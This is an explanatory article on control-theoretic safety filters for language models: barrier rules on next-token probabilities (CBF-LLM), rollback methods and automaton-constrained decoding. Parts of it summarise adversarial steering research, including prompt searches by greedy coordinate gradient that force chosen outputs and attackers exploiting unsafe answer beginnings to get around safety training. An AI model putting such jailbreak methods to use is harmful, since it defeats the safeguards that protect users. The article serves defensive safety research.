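# Control-theoretic safety filters for language-model generation and agents

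## What is a safety filter, and how can text generation be described as a controlled system?

A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and changes or replaces it only when the action would risk violating a stated constraint. The idea comes from control engineering, the field behind autopilots, cruise control and robot motion, where the filter sits between a controller and the machine that carries out its commands. The controller may be a human pilot, a hand-written program or a neural network whose workings nobody can follow.

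Since 2023, researchers have tried to apply this idea to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which produce text one short piece at a time. Some of the resulting filters act on the next word, some on numbers inside the network, and some on a chatbot's whole reply. Others filter the actions of AI agents, which are language models that can operate software or equipment. The approach is attractive because control theory has theorems that guarantee a filtered system never fails if certain assumptions hold, while the usual methods of making language models behave safely have no such theorems. How far these guarantees apply to language models depends on exactly what the theorems assume. The example of a car shows what those assumptions are.

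### A car and a wall

Let a car drive straight at a wall. Its *state* is whatever an observer must know now in order to predict what comes next, and here two numbers suffice: the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The *input* is what the driver or the computer can change at each moment, in this case the acceleration. Brakes have a limit, say 5 m/s². The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the input. With k counting the time steps, x standing for the state and u for the input, control engineers write

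x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)).

The *failure set* contains the states that count as a violation. For the car, these are the states where it has hit the wall (d < 0).

Suppose the car is now 30 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. A collision is already unavoidable, because stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. Even if the driver brakes as hard as possible from this moment, the car will reach the wall at 10 m/s. A check that looks only for collisions would find nothing wrong, because the car has not hit anything yet. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) make the same point in *The Safety Filter*, a review of this family of methods, with a drone that has not collided with anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

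So a system can be unsafe even though it is not failing now. A *safe set* is a set of states from which some choice of inputs keeps the system out of the failure set for as long as required. For the car, the largest such set consists of the states with d at or above v²/10: 10 m of distance at 10 m/s, 40 m at 20 m/s, 90 m at 30 m/s. From any state outside it, failure is unavoidable. For a limited time horizon, the set of states from which failure within that horizon is unavoidable is called the *backward reachable tube*. More realistic vehicles have safe sets with more complicated shapes, but the pattern is the same. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes the largest safe set for a car on a race track, using a state of five numbers (two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turning rate). At higher speeds the set shrinks inward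 from the edges of the track, because a faster car needs a larger buffer.

Control theory uses *forward invariance* to prove safety over an infinite future, which can't be checked one step at a time. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Suppose the car brakes fully whenever d has fallen to v²/10. Then the set of states with d ≥ v²/10 is forward invariant, and since it contains no collision, a car that starts in it never collides. To prove that the set is forward invariant, it is enough to check that one step from each state in the set stays in the set.

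Safe sets are easy to find if their size doesn't matter. A robot that never moves will never bump into anything, but as Hsu and colleagues point out, some customers would be dissatisfied with it. The maximal safe set, which contains every state from which safety is possible, is the useful one because a filter built on it interferes least.

### The three parts of a filter

A safety filter has a *monitor*, a *fallback policy* and an *intervention rule*. The monitor checks whether a proposed action would leave the system in a state from which the fallback policy could still keep it safe. The fallback policy is designed only to keep the system safe, without regard to the task. The intervention rule lets the proposed action through if it passes the monitor's check and otherwise substitutes another action.

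The car's fallback is full braking. Suppose the filter checks every tenth of a second, and the car is 45 m from the wall with a driver who tries to hold 20 m/s. The monitor accepts the first two steps at that speed, which leave 43 m and then 41 m. A third would leave 39 m, less than the 40 m needed to stop, so the filter overrides the driver and brakes, and the car stops 1 m short of the wall.

If the system starts in a state from which the fallback works, and the filter replaces every action after which the fallback would no longer work, then the fallback always remains available and the system never enters the failure set. This theorem holds for any controller and even for a poor fallback, though a poor fallback makes the filter step in earlier and more often.

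It does require the monitor to be right. If the road is icy and the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 100 m, and a filter that counts on 40 m will intervene far too late. The car then crashes even though the theorem is true, because results of this sort are *conditional guarantees*, which hold only if stated premises hold. Engineers call the list of premises the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions for which they designed the system. Hsu and colleagues cite this list in answer to the complaint that safety theory promises "absolute safety". When a quantity such as wind or the behaviour of other drivers is uncertain, designers can require safety for every value within a bound, or only with high probability. With the second choice, failures can occur even when all the premises are true.

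Intervention rules also differ in how abruptly they act. The car above used a switch, which left the driver in full control until the last moment and then braked hard. Wang and colleagues note that this kind of switching restricts the controller least but can produce erratic motion when the controller keeps steering the system towards the boundary. The alternative is to make the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the system safe, usually using a barrier function.

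### The barrier condition

A barrier function h assigns each state a number, at or above 0 for states in the safe set and below 0 for the rest. The mathematics began in the 1940s, when Nagumo worked out the condition for a set to be invariant, which is that the rate of change of h must not be negative wherever h equals 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the history from Nagumo to present practice. Nagumo's condition constrains a controller only on the boundary of the safe set. Some later versions required that h never decrease, which is stricter than safety needs. If h were a car's distance from a wall, for example, the car could never move closer to the wall, even from a kilometre away.

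The modern condition lies between these. Write ḣ(x, u) for the rate at which h changes in state x under input u. Then h is a *control barrier function*, or CBF, if in every state there is some available input u with

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and on it not at all. Any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality everywhere keeps the system in the safe set (the theorem also needs the slope of h not to vanish on the boundary). If the inequality holds outside the set as well, there is a practical bonus: when noise or a modelling error pushes the system out, the same rule drives it back.

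Language models produce text in steps, so the discrete form matters more here. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, whose system CBF-LLM applies the rule to each next word, obtain it by letting h lose at most a fixed fraction of its present value per step:

h(next) − h(now) ≥ −(1 − γ) · h(now), which is the same as h(next) ≥ γ · h(now).

The decay parameter γ lies between 0 and 1. If h is at or above 0 now, it will stay there after the next step, and so after every later step. When γ = 1, h cannot decrease at all, while when γ = 0 it can drop to 0 in a single step, and the rule only forbids leaving the set.

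For the car, a good choice is h = d − v²/10, the clearance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 50 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the clearance is 10 m. With γ = 0.8, the clearance at the next step must be at least 8 m. Holding speed for a tenth of a second reduces it to exactly 8 m, so the filter allows it. At the following step the minimum is 6.4 m, but holding speed would leave only 6 m, so the filter brakes gently, at about 1 m/s². The switching filter would have waited several more steps and then braked at full force.

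A control barrier function must have an available input that satisfies the inequality in *every* state of the set. The function h = d − v²/10 meets this requirement because full braking keeps it exactly constant. If h were instead the distance to the wall, a car 10 m away at 20 m/s would have h = 10. Full braking for a tenth of a second would leave 8.03 m, which satisfies the rule. After another tenth of a second, full braking would leave only 6.1 m, but the rule requires 6.4 m, so the filter would have no permitted action. Distance separates crashed cars from uncrashed ones, but it is not a control barrier function because it leaves out speed, which is needed to determine what the brakes can still achieve.

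Once a valid h is available, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the input closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies the inequality. For the many machines whose motion depends linearly on the input, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve in real time. Finding a valid h is the hard part. According to Wang and colleagues, there is no general method, only constructions for particular classes of systems, and different valid functions give different safe sets, often smaller than the maximal one.

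### The safety value function

The second main tool replaces ingenuity with computation. It starts from a margin ℓ(x) that measures how far a state is from failure right now, with negative values inside the failure set. For the car, ℓ is the distance to the wall. The *safety value function* V gives the smallest margin that will ever occur from a state under the best available actions:

V(x) = max over policies of [ min over all times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t)) ].

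Each way of driving has a smallest distance between the car and the wall, and V is the largest of these distances over all ways of driving. Starting 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the car can at best stop 10 m short, so V = 10. Starting from 30 m at the same speed, it overshoots by at least 10 m (if the calculation lets it roll through the wall), so V = −10. A negative V means that no policy avoids failure, so the states with V at or above 0 form the maximal safe set.

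Searching through all policies is hopeless, but V satisfies a Bellman equation, a relation between the value of a state and the values of the states one step later:

V(x) = min { ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The worst moment of the future is either now or later, so V is the smaller of the present margin and the value of the best state the system can move to. A computer can find V by starting from a guess and applying this equation repeatedly. All the parts of a filter follow from V. The monitor accepts an action if V of the next state is at least 0, and the fallback is the action that makes V of the next state largest.

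The equation also links the two tools, because it implies that V(x) is never larger than the best V attainable one step later. In the safe set there is therefore always an input that keeps V from falling, so V obeys the discrete barrier rule for every γ up to 1. For the car, V equals the clearance d − v²/10.

The drawback is that V takes a lot of computation and memory. The classical method stores V on a grid, and with 100 grid points along each dimension, the race car's five numbers already need ten billion entries. Wang and colleagues recommend grids only for small systems with known equations. They recommend neural networks for large systems and reinforcement learning, which estimates V from trial and error, for systems accessible only as a black box. The theorem about the filter assumes the exact V, so it doesn't cover a learned approximation.

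### How a language model produces text

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The vocabulary is fixed and typically runs to tens of thousands of entries. Given a text, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token) = exp(score of token / T) / sum over all tokens of exp(score / T).

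T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favor high-scoring tokens. If only two tokens were possible, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would get a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. A selection step then picks a single token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The program appends this token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model.

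This loop is a dynamical system. In the notation of Miyaoka and Inoue, with x(k) for the text after k steps and t(k) for the token chosen at step k,

x(k+1) = x(k) ⊕ t(k),

where ⊕ means "attach at the end". Next text = text plus chosen token. The text is the state, and whoever influences the choice of token holds the input. The simplest filter of this kind sets the probability of unwanted tokens to zero before the selection step and rescales the rest, which is the technique of *constrained decoding*. Sampling stays random, but the random draw can no longer produce a token that the filter has removed.

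The network that turns the text into scores is a stack of layers, usually several dozen. At each layer, every token position has a *hidden state*, a vector that typically contains thousands of numbers. Each layer modifies the vectors from the previous layer, partly through self-attention, which moves information between positions. The scores for the next token are computed from the last layer's vector at the last position. Hidden states offer a second point of intervention. In *activation steering*, a program adds a vector to them while the model runs, which can change the output without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. Hidden states also introduce a second kind of time, because they change from layer to layer while the model computes one token, as well as from token to token as the text grows.

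*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways in which text generation differs from the systems of classical control. First, its states and time are discrete. Second, its state grows because each step lengthens the text, whereas a car is always described by the same few numbers. Third, each new token comes either from outside or from the model, whereas a driver's input and the laws of motion act on a car at the same time.

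Text generation is easier to filter than a car's motion in some ways. Text has no states between two tokens, so the filter doesn't have to account for what happens between checks, as a car's filter does. The one-step dynamics are also known perfectly, because adding a given token always produces the same text, whereas ice on the road can change how a car responds. Since the vocabulary is finite, a filter can in principle try every token in turn. However, text has no equivalent of a car's measurable distance to a wall, and no formula gives the margin between a half-finished sentence and an insult. Designers have to score text with a classifier, usually another neural network, and any guarantee then refers to the classifier's score. Looking more than one token ahead is also hard, because the continuation depends on the model's own later choices and often on a human reply.

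Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, cover the case with a human in the loop. Their example is a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. A content check would find nothing wrong with the advice to put the food in a bowl and the bowl in the microwave, but a few turns later there may be a metal bowl in the microwave. The conversation is in the same position as the car at 30 m, except that the chatbot could have prevented the trouble by asking for a microwave-safe bowl. In their formulation, the state is the AI's internal representation of the interaction and the action is its next utterance. The human is treated as an opponent who can give any reply the designers consider possible. This adds a layer to the value function, because the AI maximises the smallest margin along the way while the imagined human minimises it. Bajcsy and Fisac propose how to build such a filter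 and prove the filter theorem for this setting, with the same three parts and the same premise that the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. That premise is much harder to meet when the monitor has to predict what people will do.

### The choices every design has to make

The designer of a safety filter for a language model must decide what counts as the state, how long a step lasts and what the filter may change. Published designs use a few combinations of these choices.

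| State | One time step | What the filter changes | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text so far | One token | The token probabilities, through a mask that sets some to zero | A text that a classifier scores as toxic or that breaks a formal rule |
| Hidden state, followed along the text | One token | The hidden state, through an added vector | A hidden state in a region that a classifier links to harmful output |
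| Hidden state, followed through the network | One layer | The hidden state, through an added vector | The same, judged at a later layer |
| The conversation | One turn | The reply, through a replacement | A harmful answer, or harm to the user some turns later |
| The outside world, seen through text | One action of the agent | The action, through a replacement | A collision, an empty bank account |

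Each row has a different difficulty. When the state is the text, the next state is certain but the failure set is vague. Hidden states are continuous, so the gradients and quadratic programs of classical barrier functions apply to them, but what a region of that space means has to be learned from examples. In the last row, failure is measurable. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), whose filter ReGuard replaces the actions of agents, gives the example of a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. But nobody has the equations of the outside world, and the agent knows the world's state only through a description in words.

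The table omits some ways to influence a language model. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts control-inspired interventions into changes to the prompt, edits to the model's parameters and changes to its activations (hidden states). Editing parameters alters the controller before it runs, so it is not filtering in the sense used here. Prompts are a legitimate control input, but in most deployments the user writes them, which makes the user an outside disturbance to the filter and sometimes an attacker.

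### The first works, 2023

Prompts were nevertheless where the control theory of language models began, with two papers that asked what outputs a prompt can force.

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) was prompted by an incident in which users talked a newly released chatbot into saying things that ordinary readers found disturbing, and its owner restricted access. The paper treats a language model as a discrete-time random dynamical system. The system's state is the window of most recent tokens that the model can take in. The paper calls this the "neural state", but the term does not refer to hidden states. A state is *reachable* if some input leads to it. The model is *controllable* if, for every meaningful sentence, some input leads to that sentence almost surely. "Meaningful" here covers whatever people could have written on the Internet, including recombinations of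 it, as opposed to random strings.

Soatto and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in this sense, so a skilled adversary can steer it anywhere. Their sufficient condition for controllability requires a certain map from inputs to outputs to be one-to-one and onto. The argument that real models come close to this rests on a postulate that they call the most fragile element of the analysis and could not test. Their experiments concern a side question, whether language models can judge which of two answers people prefer.

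In October 2023 Bhargava and colleagues measured how often a short prompt could make a chosen token the model's most probable next token. They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia text and searched for prompts to place in front of each one. For prompts of up to three tokens they used their own search method. For four to ten they used greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm known from work on "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to produce what its makers have trained it to refuse. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. Prompts of ten tokens or fewer could make the passage's actual next token the most probable one more than 97% of the time. They could do the same for each of the 75 tokens the model had rated most probable at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn uniformly from the whole range, from the most likely token to the least likely, the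 figure for Falcon-7b dropped to 46%. Even so, prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least probable tokens the most probable.

These percentages are lower limits, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. The paper also proves a limit on what prompts can do in a single self-attention layer. If the output that the fixed text produces by itself is too far from the desired output, no prompt of a given length can correct it, and the distance that a prompt can correct grows in proportion to its length. The experiments cover only one output token under greedy decoding, and the theorem covers only one component of the network, while a filter would need results for whole passages. The experiments do show that a low probability is no protection against someone who controls the prompt, so a designer cannot leave an output out of the failure analysis just because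 the model is very unlikely to produce it.

Neither team built a filter, but Soatto and colleagues sketched one. They give the chatbot a second input of its own, separate from the user's. The aim is to choose this input so that an adversary needs as many turns as possible to reach a toxic state, while harmless conversations change as little as possible. They mention barrier methods as one way to do this. The chatbot could simulate its own continuations and estimate the probability of reaching a toxic state, which would let it act well before it got there. They expected that solving this optimisation problem for the models of the day would require simplifying assumptions, such as linear dynamics.

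## Can a barrier rule on each next token keep text acceptable?

CBF-LLM (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) was the first system to apply a control barrier function to generated text. It does not model an adversary or simulate long conversations, so it is much simpler than the filter that Soatto and colleagues had sketched. At each step, a classifier scores the text with each candidate next token added, and the filter removes the tokens that would lower the score too much. Miyaoka and Inoue first tried this on a single opening sentence. Their extended paper of November 2025 adds a theorem, a test on 50 openings and a version that looks several tokens ahead.

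### One step of the filter

The filter sits between the language model and the step that selects the next token. It does not change the model's weights and needs no training of its own, so an engineer can add it to any model that exposes its token probabilities and remove it later.

It does need a function h that is at or above 0 for acceptable texts and below 0 for the rest. In the experiments "acceptable" means positive in tone. Miyaoka and Inoue took an existing classifier, a small language model of the RoBERTa type that other researchers had trained to label texts as negative, neutral or positive. It gives each label a score, the three scores add up to 1, and

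h(text) = positive score − the larger of the negative and neutral scores.

A text with scores of 0.7 for positive, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for negative has h = 0.5. h is above 0 exactly when "positive" is the top label, so a neutral text counts as a failure.

One step then runs as follows:

1. The language model computes the probability of every token.
2. Starting with the most probable token, the filter attaches each candidate to the text and the classifier scores the result.
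3. If h(new text) is at least γ · h(text), the token keeps its probability. Otherwise its probability becomes zero.
4. Once the filter has found 30 permitted tokens it stops searching, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1, and passes them to the selection step.

Suppose the text so far has h = 0.5 and only four tokens are possible. With γ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The table gives the filtered probabilities for this value of γ and for the two extremes.

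| Token | Model's probability | h with this token added | Filtered, γ = 0 | Filtered, γ = 0.4 | Filtered, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.526 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.316 | 0.667 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.333 | 1 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Token A is the model's most probable next token, and the text's score would stay positive with it. At γ = 0.4 the filter removes it anyway, because the score would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in one step. Miyaoka and Inoue intend this, because they want to exclude tokens that "give the conversation a dubious tone" as well as those that make the text unacceptable.

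This margin shrinks quickly, however. If a text's score fell as far as the rule allowed at every step, the minimum allowed score would be 0.2, then 0.08, then 0.032, and about 0.005 after five tokens. So γ limits how quickly a text may get worse, while how bad it may eventually become depends only on where the classifier's zero is set.

### The smallest change to the probabilities

A filter for a car picks the input closest to what the driver proposed. For probabilities, "closest" needs a definition, and Miyaoka and Inoue use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the model's distribution over tokens and Q the filtered one, it is

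D(Q‖P) = sum over all tokens t of Q(t) · ln( Q(t) / P(t) ).

The divergence of Q from P is 0 when the two are the same and grows as Q gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under P. The paper proves that, among all distributions that give blocked tokens zero probability, the rescaled distribution has the smallest divergence from P.

The proof is short. Blocked tokens have Q = 0 and drop out of the sum. For the others, one minimises the sum subject to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, using a Lagrange multiplier λ, which leads to

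ln( Q(t) / P(t) ) + 1 + λ = 0.

Since λ is the same for every token, the ratio Q(t)/P(t) is the same for every permitted token. Each permitted token's probability is therefore multiplied by 1/S, where S is the total probability of the permitted tokens under P, and the divergence is −ln S. In the example with γ = 0.4, tokens B and C have a total probability of S = 0.45, so each one's probability is multiplied by 2.22 and the divergence is −ln 0.45 = 0.80. Giving B and C a probability of 0.5 each would also obey the rule, but the divergence would be 0.86. The divergence is 0.05 at γ = 0 and 1.90 at γ = 1.

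The theorem covers one token at a time. A permitted token may lead to a passage where the filter has to block nearly every candidate. A filter that minimised the change to the whole text would make such a token less likely in advance, but CBF-LLM does not. The implementation also changes slightly more than the minimum, because it keeps only the first thirty permitted tokens as candidates.

The theorem has nothing to do with safety, since it would hold even if h returned random numbers. The safety claim rests on the barrier rule alone. That rule keeps h at or above 0 if h starts there on the opening text, but h is only the classifier's score.

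### What the filter did to Llama 3

The 2024 experiment used Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to continue the sentence "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". Miyaoka and Inoue generated 100 continuations of up to 30 tokens and counted how many candidate tokens each filter rejected per text. The average was 210 at γ = 0 (where the rule reduces to a plain blocklist), 138 at γ = 0.2, and 162 at γ = 0.7.

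The stricter rule probably rejects fewer tokens because it keeps the text further from the boundary, where fewer continuations risk crossing it. Plots of h during generation fit this explanation. The scores clustered around two separate levels both without a filter and with the blocklist, but around a single level at γ = 0.7.

The paper counts all the filtered texts as positive, including one from the blocklist that contains the line "The world is too great and your work is too tiny," addressed to the future researcher.

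For the extended paper, Miyaoka and Inoue took 50 posts from a collection of Reddit conversations and used the first five tokens of each as an opening. They chose only openings that had a positive h and that Llama 3, without the filter, had continued into text with a negative h. They then ran the filter with γ between 0 and 1, again for up to 30 new tokens. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, graded the results for positiveness and naturalness on a scale the table below gives as 0 to 1.

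| γ | Positiveness | Naturalness | Blocked tokens per text | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.114 |
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 | 0.141 |
| 0.2 | 0.356 | 0.333 | 299 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 | 0.137 |
| 0.6 | 0.350 | 0.347 | 335 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 10,500 | 0.548 |

Filtering raised positiveness by about 0.12 and added roughly 0.03 seconds per token. Some of that gain may come from how the openings were selected. Llama 3 draws tokens at random, so an opening that it once continued badly will often turn out better on a second try, even without a filter. Miyaoka and Inoue do not say whether the unfiltered texts in the comparison are new or the same ones used to select the openings. If they are the same ones, the baseline is too low.

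The parameter γ distinguishes a barrier rule from a blocklist, but changing it between 0 and 0.6 made almost no difference. Positiveness stayed between 0.350 and 0.368 and was highest at γ = 0. Naturalness and the number of blocked tokens went up and down without a pattern, and the reduction in blocked tokens seen in 2024 reappeared only at γ = 0.2 and 0.6. With 50 openings and no error bars, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Miyaoka and Inoue interpret the table as showing that γ adjusts a trade-off, but the evidence for that comes mostly from the last row.

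At γ = 1, where the score may never fall, the filter rejected about 350 candidates for each token it accepted. With only the classifier's score mattering, one continuation of "I agree with you on" ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". GPT-5-mini still rated these texts only slightly less natural than those at γ = 0.8, so its ratings deserve some caution too.

### Looking three tokens ahead

If a filter checks every token, it rejects sentences that start badly but end well. The extended paper gives the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter would probably cut off at "clumsy". The proposed remedy is to judge several tokens at once. Llama 3 generates a block of three tokens, and the program keeps the block if the text with the block added passes the barrier test. Once it has K such blocks, it picks one at random, favoring more probable ones.

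Miyaoka and Inoue compared this at γ = 0.2 with blockwise best-of-K, an earlier method that draws K blocks and keeps the highest-scoring one, however low its score.

| K | Method | Share of texts not positive | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | CBF-LLM, three tokens ahead | 0.00 | 0.722 | 0.157 |
| 2 | Blockwise best-of-K | 0.30 | 0.592 | 0.309 |
| 4 | CBF-LLM, three tokens ahead | 0.00 | 0.718 | 0.333 |
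| 4 | Blockwise best-of-K | 0.02 | 0.695 | 0.655 |
| 5 | CBF-LLM, three tokens ahead | 0.00 | 0.727 | 0.419 |
| 5 | Blockwise best-of-K | 0.00 | 0.701 | 1.05 |

The paper says GPT-5-mini graded the texts for naturalness, but it doesn't say what judged whether they were positive. The judge was most likely the RoBERTa classifier, since the paper defines a positive text as one with h at or above 0, and h comes from that classifier. If so, the share of texts that were not positive had to be zero, because the program discards every block that would take h below 0. The result would confirm that the code works, but it would not be independent evidence that the texts are positive. The closest thing to such evidence is the earlier experiment, in which GPT-5-mini gave about 0.36 out of 1 to texts whose h had stayed at or above 0 throughout.

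The comparison at K = 2 is also unequal, because best-of-K draws two blocks and must use one of them, even if both are bad, while CBF-LLM keeps drawing until two have passed. Best-of-K took about twice as long per token, even though CBF-LLM can make more draws. The paper doesn't explain this, but perhaps the two programs were not equally well optimised.

The naturalness scores also need careful interpretation. They are around 0.72 here, while unfiltered text from the same model and openings scored 0.375 in the first experiment. The selection rule may contribute to this difference because it counts probability twice. Llama 3 already writes likely blocks more often, and the program favours them again when it chooses among the blocks. If two permitted blocks have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the program chooses the first 90% of the time at K = 2 and 94% of the time when K is large. This double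 counting works like a lower temperature and tends to produce more conventional prose. It also means that the theorem about the smallest change does not apply to the version with lookahead.

Three tokens are too few for the sentence about the clumsy person, where the compliment comes six or more tokens after the insult. A longer block would reach the compliment, but the number of possible blocks grows exponentially with length, and acceptable ones may be rare. The guarantee also becomes weaker because it covers the text only at the end of each block, so someone watching the words appear one by one could read the insult before the compliment.

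### Fragments and dead ends

The filter applies its classifier to unfinished texts, although the classifier was trained on whole ones. Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that it may misjudge "It is a" even if it judges "It is a nice day." correctly. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, by Rashid, Wu and colleagues, describes the same weakness in methods that choose tokens with a reward model, a network trained to predict which texts people prefer. Reward models have usually learned to score only complete texts, so using them on unfinished ones can lead to poor token choices.

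When a text runs to its natural end, the last check scores a complete text, which is the task the classifier was trained for. Wrong scores before that point affect which sentences the filter lets the model produce. In the experiments, though, most texts broke off mid-sentence at the 30-token limit, so even their final scores were for fragments.

Even a perfectly accurate classifier would not solve another problem. A score for the tone so far omits where the sentence is heading, just as the car's distance to the wall omits its speed. The words "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but" contain nothing unkind, yet any reader knows that the compliment is about to be withdrawn. A valid h would have to include both the tone and the direction of the sentence, which would bring it close to the safety value function V.

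The car always had a permitted input because it could brake fully. Nobody has shown that a language model always has a permitted next token, but CBF-LLM assumes it does. Its published algorithm assumes there are at least 30, because it keeps searching until it has found that many. The algorithm doesn't specify what to do if it reaches the end of the vocabulary (about 128,000 entries for Llama 3) with fewer. The version with lookahead would similarly keep drawing blocks forever if none passed.

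Dead ends are most likely when h is near 0, which is where a safety filter is needed. If γ is below 1 and h is comfortably above 0, a bland token that hardly changes the score will pass, and there were evidently enough such tokens in the experiments with γ up to 0.8. The allowed drop in the score shrinks as h approaches 0. With h = 0.01 and γ = 0.8, the score may drop by no more than 0.002, and even a comma can lower it by more than that. The filter is then almost as strict as at γ = 1. Filters that enforce exact rules, such as the grammar of a programming language, can also run into dead ends.

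Ending the text is the equivalent of full braking, because the score of a finished text cannot fall. A filter could use this as its fallback policy whenever no permitted token is left. The theorem about h would then hold without the extra assumption, but the text would break off mid-sentence. In 2024 Miyaoka and Inoue rejected a related idea, stopping as soon as a text turns undesirable, because such a strong intervention would waste the language model's abilities.

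This analysis assumes that the text begins inside the safe set. The 50 openings were selected to do so, but a user's message may not. If the text so far has h = −0.5, the rule with γ = 0.4 requires at least −0.2 after the next token, and with γ = 0 it requires at least 0. A smaller γ is therefore stricter outside the safe set, the reverse of its effect inside. In a car, the same inequality would bring the system back to safety if the brakes were strong enough. One token can rarely turn an angry paragraph into a cheerful one, so a filter that scored the user's words along with the reply could have no permitted token at the first step. Scoring only the reply would avoid this, but the classifier would then score an answer without the question as context.

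Text with a positive tone can also be unsafe. This filter would pass cheerful instructions for something dangerous and reject a sober warning. The 2024 paper mentions toxic text as a possible target but tests only sentiment. A later paper from the same group, *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions* by Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka, applies the method to keep Llama 3 8B on a given subject. They found it effective both under neutral conditions and when they tried to disrupt the conversation, which makes it a useful test for a tutoring program. The later work most relevant to harmful content changes another part of the design.

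### Going back to an earlier token

Unlike a car, a program that generates text can undo its last few steps, as long as nobody has read the words yet. It deletes some tokens and continues from the shorter text, an operation called *rollback*. This can get the program out of a dead end without an abrupt stop or a weaker rule.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that a language model that has begun an unsafe answer tends to continue unsafely, and that attackers exploit this to get around safety training. This is a further reason to go back, because correcting only the next token leaves the unsafe beginning in place, where it still influences every later probability.

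Rollback takes little computation. As a language model runs, it keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for each token it has processed. *ATLAS-RTC* (2026), a controller for the output of AI agents, removes the end of this cache when its estimate of risk passes a critical threshold. The model can then resume from the earlier point without reprocessing the whole text, and the controller permits only tokens that fit the required format. At lower levels of risk, the controller uses milder corrections or none.

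*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies rollback to harmful content. A separate guard model checks the output while a buffer holds the newest tokens. If the guard detects a problem, the program discards the buffered tokens, and the language model criticises its own attempt before trying again.

The criticism step is there because retrying from the same token may well fail again. Suppose an attacker's prompt makes the model go wrong nine times out of ten from a given token. Five independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of all failing. To do better, the program can go back further, to a point before failure became so likely, or change the probabilities before it tries again.

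*RBCBF*, presented at ICML in 2026, combines the two. Earlier rollback methods react to a sign of trouble at the current token, which is a poor guide to where the trouble began. RBCBF treats a violation at the end of a text as the result of risk that built up along the way. It adds up the risk over the tokens written so far, uses the total to find the part of the text that decided the outcome, and returns to a token there. It then corrects the next-token probabilities under several rules at once, so that the new attempt does not simply repeat the old one. In tests with jailbreak-style prompts, it produced fewer harmful responses than earlier rollback methods and other interventions during generation, and violations recurred substantially less often after a correction.

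Rollback does not provide the forward invariance that a barrier rule is meant to provide, because the unfinished text may leave the safe set many times. The aim is to keep such text from reaching the reader. To guarantee this, the program would need to find an acceptable continuation from some earlier token within a limited number of attempts, or have a reliable fallback such as a fixed refusal. It would also have to withhold each token until rollback could no longer remove it. Chatbots usually display words as they write them, so this would make the user wait one token longer for each token of rollback allowed.

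## Which rules can be enforced exactly on tokens and tool calls?

Rollback gets a program out of a dead end it has already entered. When the constraint is a formal rule, such as "every bracket that opens must close", the program can identify dead ends in advance and never enter them. This requires no classifier, so the guarantee applies to the text itself rather than to a classifier's score.

### An automaton beside the model

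The usual tool is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one token at a time and stores only its current state. It has a start state, one or more accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and token. A text satisfies the rule if the automaton is in an accepting state after the last token.

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the phrase "gets cold" must appear somewhere in the text. An automaton with three states can check this rule on text of any length. It starts in A and moves to B when it reads "gets". From B, "cold" takes it to C, the accepting state, which it never leaves. Another "gets" keeps it in B, and any other word sends it back to A.

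A filter runs the automaton alongside the language model. At every step it must know whether the remaining tokens are enough to satisfy the rule, and it finds this out by working backwards from the end. Let L(r) be the set of automaton states from which some continuation of exactly r tokens ends in an accepting state. Then

L(0) = the accepting states,

L(r) = the states from which at least one token leads into L(r − 1).

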